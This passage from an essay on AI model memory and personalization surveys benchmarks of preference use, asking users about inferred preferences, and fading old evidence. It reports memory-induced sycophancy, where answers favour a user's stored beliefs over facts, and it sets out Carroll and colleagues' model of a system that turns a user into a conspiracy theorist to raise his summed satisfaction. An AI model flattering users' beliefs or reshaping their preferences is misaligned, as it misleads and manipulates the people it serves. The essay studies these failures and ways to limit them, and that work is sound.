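This case comes from *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of 1,227 such pairs of situations. Each pair has the same stored preference and request, and only the circumstances differ. When eight models chose from four ready-made replies, they got both situations right in 23.6% to 66.4% of pairs. When the same models wrote their own answers, both were appropriate in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs, and the models used the preference both times in 71.0% to 92.0%.

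Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both versions of the coffee case. But when it wrote its own answer for the user with little credit, it satisfied the preference by dropping the request, advising them to skip the urn and get coffee later at another shop.

Choosing and writing were scored differently, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. But even on pairs where a model had chosen correctly in both situations, it used the preference in both written answers at least 71.8% of the time. The assistant could therefore draft one answer with the preference and one without, then choose between them. Lu and colleagues didn't test that, and, given the memory study, a model acting as judge may pick the personalised draft too often.

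A stricter instruction that distinguished between a preference being true and it applying to the situation helped somewhat, raising GPT-6 Astra's share of pairs with two appropriate answers from 17.9% to 26.8%. Filtering memories by topic wouldn't help, because coffee preferences are relevant to ordering coffee in both situations. The preference passed a relevance check for both sides of 98.6% of pairs.

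The situations are invented, and a language model scored the written answers. Some of the answers counted as correct are debatable, since a person with that taste in coffee might prefer to go without. Two annotators agreed almost perfectly about when the preference applied in a sample of 200 revised pairs, but neither was the user.

### Irrelevant memories and stored beliefs

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests three other ways to overdo personalization: bringing up personal details that the question doesn't call for, agreeing with the user against the facts, and giving much the same answer to different questions. Its 1,700 test items concern 20 simulated users, whose profiles come from long artificial dialogues. Adding a memory system lowered models' scores by 26.2% to 61.1%.

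Part of that drop is unavoidable, because a model without memory can't mention an irrelevant personal detail and so scores nearly 100% on that part of the test. Comparing the memory systems with each other is more useful. With GPT-4o-mini, the system that was best at recalling facts about the user, MEMOS, cut the overall score from 83 to 42, while plain retrieval of old passages cut it only to 56. Hu and colleagues also found that memory systems returned entries even for questions unrelated to anything stored. Models then gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the question, for equal lengths of text.

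*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models sets of 4 to 16 memories and measured three kinds of failure. In cross-domain leakage, a memory from one part of life affects an unrelated answer, such as when a school experience turns up in medical advice. In memory-induced sycophancy, an answer that should be objective instead favours a belief the user once expressed. The third failure is not using a memory when the model should. The median failure rates were 53% for leakage, 97.8% for sycophancy and 16.5% for not using a relevant memory.

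These rates overstate the everyday risk. The cases came from an automated search for ones that would make models fail, and a leakage or sycophancy case counted as a failure if any one of three answers went wrong. A rate of 53% therefore means that between 22% and 53% of single answers failed, depending on how evenly failures were spread across the cases. For sycophancy, the range is 72% to 98%, which is still very high for questions whose right answer doesn't depend on who is asking.

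Filtering the memories before the model reads them reduces these failures but also removes useful memories:

| Filter | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failure to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum similarity to the question | 50% | 88% | 20% |
| Similarity of at least 60% | 0% | 14% | 97% |
| A language model picks the memories | 31% | Almost unchanged | 27% |

The system in the middle row hardly counts as an assistant with memory. Pulipaka and colleagues got a better balance with an instruction, written by an automatic optimiser, to sort memories into directly relevant, contextually relevant and irrelevant, and never to treat the user's opinions as facts. This is a reason for a preference profile to store "believes that X" separately from "wants answers in style Y", because the assistant should hardly ever let the user's beliefs decide a question of fact.

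### How to ask about an inferred preference

An assistant can often settle what a history leaves open by asking. For the user who picked the shorter reply in eight of ten pairs, it could show the entry "You chose the shorter reply in 8 of 10 comparisons, and it was often the blunter one too." The user could open the ten pairs, then tick any of these readings that fit:

- I like short replies in general.
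- I was on my phone or in a hurry.
- I wanted the blunter answer, whatever its length.
- Something else, or no particular reason.

Users need to see the choices behind a description because the description alone is too easy to accept. Few people will object to "values honesty", and the personas Ryan and colleagues generated often seemed to fit strangers. Seeing the pairs they chose between may also remind users of the circumstances, such as being on a train. Offering several interpretations is better than asking the user to confirm one, since a user shown only "likes short replies" may agree without considering that they wanted short replies because they were on a phone.

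The user should then be able to limit the entry to a device, a task or a group of recipients, reword it, or delete it. Deleting the entry also has to block the inference behind it, because otherwise the system may read the same ten pairs the next night and write the entry again.

The assistant needs more than a ticked box to confirm that a user holds a value. It could ask whether the user would want a blunt review of their business plan even if the review concluded that the plan would fail, and why. An answer such as "yes, because I'd rather lose a week than my savings" gives a reason and accepts a loss. On Frankfurt's and Watson's views, that answer is much closer than a ticked box to what makes a desire the person's own.

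Constant questions would be a nuisance, so the assistant should ask when a mistake would matter. Suppose there is a 52% chance that a preference is real, and missing a real preference does 1 unit of harm. If storing a false preference does equal harm, the expected harm is 0.48 from storing the preference and 0.52 from dropping it, so a question that settles the matter is worth up to 0.48. If the preference is a formatting taste and a false entry does only 0.1 units of harm, the expected harm from storing it falls to 0.048, and the question is worth a tenth as much. The assistant can then try the format and let the user undo it.

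Current products offer part of this. ChatGPT, for example, lets users correct its memory summary. According to Pulipaka and colleagues, extracted system prompts suggest that assistants usually load a fixed set of memories at the start of each conversation. If so, each entry needs to include any condition on when it applies, such as "prefers short replies when on a phone", because the assistant will load the entry whether or not the user is on a phone.

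*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* warns that a predicted preference for personalised replies isn't consent to collect, keep or disclose personal information.

### Helping people who have no answer yet

Asking a user about a preference works only if the user has one to report. In the sweater experiment by Saracay and colleagues, people who couldn't answer a question usually could after seeing examples or an explanation. The team modeled such users using a distinction from economics. Shoppers can state a preference about search features, such as price, as soon as someone asks. They need to see options before they can judge experience features, such as the look of a print. For credence features, such as the difference between two fabrics, they need an explanation.

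Saracay and colleagues then tested five language models as shopping agents for simulated users of this kind, 100 each for clothes, films and books. The agent talked to the user for up to five turns, searched a catalogue and recommended five items. It succeeded if the user picked the target, an item that a real customer had bought or rated highly.

No agent succeeded more than 56% of the time in any of the three categories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target in 94.3% of cases when it received all the preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of users picked the right item after a conversation. GPT-5.2 succeeded with 57.0% of users when questions alone could reveal every preference, and with 27.7% when some preferences required examples or explanations.

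The agents asked plenty of questions, but the median number of explanations was zero for all five agents. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked users to confirm something they had already made clear. Giving agents the customer's past ratings didn't help. With GPT-4.1 mini, success on clothes fell from 42% to 34%, though the drop could be chance. Describing the example items fully raised that model's average success from 36% to 46%.

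This suggests that an assistant should show users examples before asking what they prefer. Someone who can't say how much detail they want in a medical answer could compare two versions, with a note on what the shorter one omits. A screen for confirming stored preferences can't help here, because it covers only what the user has already expressed in some way.

The simulation makes the task too easy in one respect, because an agent can't talk a shopper into a preference they would otherwise never have had. Each simulated user has a fixed target, so every preference exists in advance. The agent may fail to bring one out, but the right message reveals it permanently.

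### Does asking change the answer?

Kanwal and Tran argue that asking people for a preference can change it. They cite experiments going back to the 1950s in which people who had chosen between two things came to like the chosen one more and the rejected one less. Later research found that this happens most when the original preference was weak or uncertain, which is also when an assistant would want to ask. A user who had no real view on length may tick "I like short replies" and then start choosing short replies because they have described themselves that way.

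Questions can shape a user's preferences, as the objection says, but so can never asking, because the assistant still has to write replies of some length and users get used to those too. A question at least lets the user notice the influence and resist it. There is also some evidence that the answers are informative. In experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, corrections improved predictions of held-out choices, although someone who has just said they love emotional films may also choose films to match.

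Developers can measure how much a question suggests its own answer. They could show half of their users an inferred entry, such as "prefers short replies", and ask whether it is right, then ask the other half an open question about reply length. If 80% of the first group agree with the entry but only 50% of the second group mention a similar preference, much of the agreement may come from how the question was asked. Some people in the second group may also have forgotten to mention a real preference, so the developer should check which reply lengths both groups choose a few weeks later.

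Shuffling the readings and including "no particular reason" reduces the effect. If the user seems to be forming a preference on the spot, the assistant can store the answer as provisional and let them try both styles before asking again.

### Letting old evidence fade

Some entries have an end date, such as "Short replies while I'm travelling this week", which should lapse when the week is over. The assistant should review most other entries after a set time instead of deleting them, because a user may still have an allergy they haven't mentioned for six months. Stated wishes can probably wait longer for review than inferred ones, because most returning PRISM participants still agreed with what they had written two years earlier.

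Recent choices can also count for more than old ones. One simple rule halves a record's weight every h days, so a record that is t days old has a weight of

0.5^(t/h)

Suppose the man who gave up meat after three hundred requests for meat recipes makes one recipe request a day. If a request's weight halves every h days, vegetarian requests make up about 1 − 0.5^(d/h) of the total weight after d days without a lapse. With a half-life of 30 days, they reach half of the total weight after 30 days and 80% after 70. With a half-life of 7 days, they reach those shares after 7 and 16 days.

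Discounting old choices faster makes the profile noisier. With one choice a day, a 30-day half-life makes an estimate about as precise as one from 87 equally weighted choices, while a 7-day half-life reduces that number to about 20. For a user who picks the shorter reply 80% of the time, the standard error of that estimated rate rises from about 4 percentage points to about 9. A developer could use a short half-life for things that change quickly, such as what someone is cooking, and a long one for tone.

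A user's earlier request should sometimes take priority over a newer one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her assistant to help her get healthier and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and order fast food. An assistant that favours recent evidence would place the order, even though her first request was meant to overrule this one. The assistant could have asked her at the start how she wanted to be able to cancel the instruction to refuse, for example only after a day's delay.

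### When a system makes its own profile come true

An assistant that writes only short replies gets no evidence about long ones. If it also treats each reply that draws no complaint as evidence that the user prefers short replies, it will grow more confident of this whether or not it is true. Counting only the user's choices between real alternatives is safer but slower. If one reply in twenty comes with a longer version, collecting twenty comparisons takes 400 replies.

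The user may also change to fit the profile. Carroll and colleagues model this with a person whose reward function can shift, partly because of the AI system's actions. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them at first and scores the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later exposure at +100.

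Suppose there are ten steps and doing nothing scores 0. If a system adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment, showing him conspiracy theories every time scores −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, so the system will convert him. If it scores all ten steps by his original preferences, the total is −1,000, so it does nothing.

Freezing the profile a user starts with can keep their preferences from changing. If Bob starts using the system after his conversion, ten more exposures score a total of +1,000 under his starting preferences, so a system that follows them will keep his preferences as they are. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. An assistant that fixes a profile in a user's first week could likewise preserve a habit the user would otherwise soon have outgrown.

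The numbers alone can't show that the influence is bad, because the same numbers would fit a student who hates a subject for one lesson and loves it for the next nine. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count over time and find flaws in all of them. Some reward influence that people may not want, and others are so cautious that in many settings the system may do nothing.

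Kanwal and Tran accept that assistants will influence people and propose limits on how. One of their five constraints, bounded influence, compares a person's expected preferences under the assistant with those under some baseline:

gap(t) = distance between expected preferences at time t with the assistant and with the baseline

gap(t) ≤ δ for every t, and Σ gap(t) ≤ B

Nobody can observe what a user would have wanted without the assistant, so a developer would have to compare groups of users. One group could get an assistant that follows its profile of each user, while the other gets a random mix of long and short replies. Both groups would judge the same new pairs of replies each month. If the rates at which they pick the shorter reply differ by 1, 3 and 6 points in the first three months, the total difference is 10 points. With a monthly limit δ of 5 points and a total limit B of 8, the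 assistant exceeds both limits in the third month.

The formula needs some repair. Kanwal and Tran present δ as a limit on the speed of change, but it limits the size of the gap, so it would allow a jump of 5 points overnight. Because B limits a running total, even a steady gap of 1 point would exceed a limit of 8 in the ninth month.

Another of their constraints, reflective endorsement, requires that the person not reject the course of events when they look back at the end. Bob wouldn't reject it, because by then he likes conspiracy theories. Other constraints have to protect him, such as bounded influence or the rule against making the factual beliefs behind someone's preferences less accurate. A user's approval is therefore weaker evidence when the assistant has had a long time to produce it. It would be stronger evidence if the user had recently spent a few weeks with the other style.

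Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the distance measure and the limits open, and they say these choices are partly moral. They also think the requirements should grow with a system's influence. Learning that a user prefers bullet points hardly requires a control group, but an assistant that someone consults every day about their health or marriage might need one.

### What to do with the ten choices

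The user with the ten pairs has so far given the assistant very little to go on. Asking about the phone, repeating some pairs after a week, and offering new pairs that set short, gentle replies against long, blunt ones would lead to one of these results:

| What the new evidence shows | What to store | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| The user often reverses their choice on the same pair | No preference, only the dated records | Ignores the pattern and uses the shared model |
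| Shorter replies on the phone, no clear pattern at a desk | "Short replies when on a phone" | Shortens replies on the phone only, and keeps warnings and other critical points |
| Shorter replies everywhere, even when they are gentler | "Likes short text" | Lets the taste govern length and layout, but not which risks or objections to mention |
| Blunter replies in several kinds of task, even when they are longer, but the user hasn't confirmed why | "Often picks the blunter reply", with the tasks and dates | Offers a blunter version, and asks before treating frankness as a value |
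| The same choices, and the user endorses frankness and gives a reason | "Values frankness", in the user's own words, with a date for review | States objections and bad news plainly across tasks, unless another of the user's values matters more |
| Nothing clear yet | "Chose the shorter reply in 8 of 10 comparisons; device unknown" | Uses the shared model and offers a shorter version |

More than one row can apply, since a user may value frankness and also want short replies on their phone. If the user never answers the question about frankness, the entry should stay where it is, even if they keep choosing blunt replies. The user would then get the usual gentle draft of a condolence note and could still ask for a plainer one.
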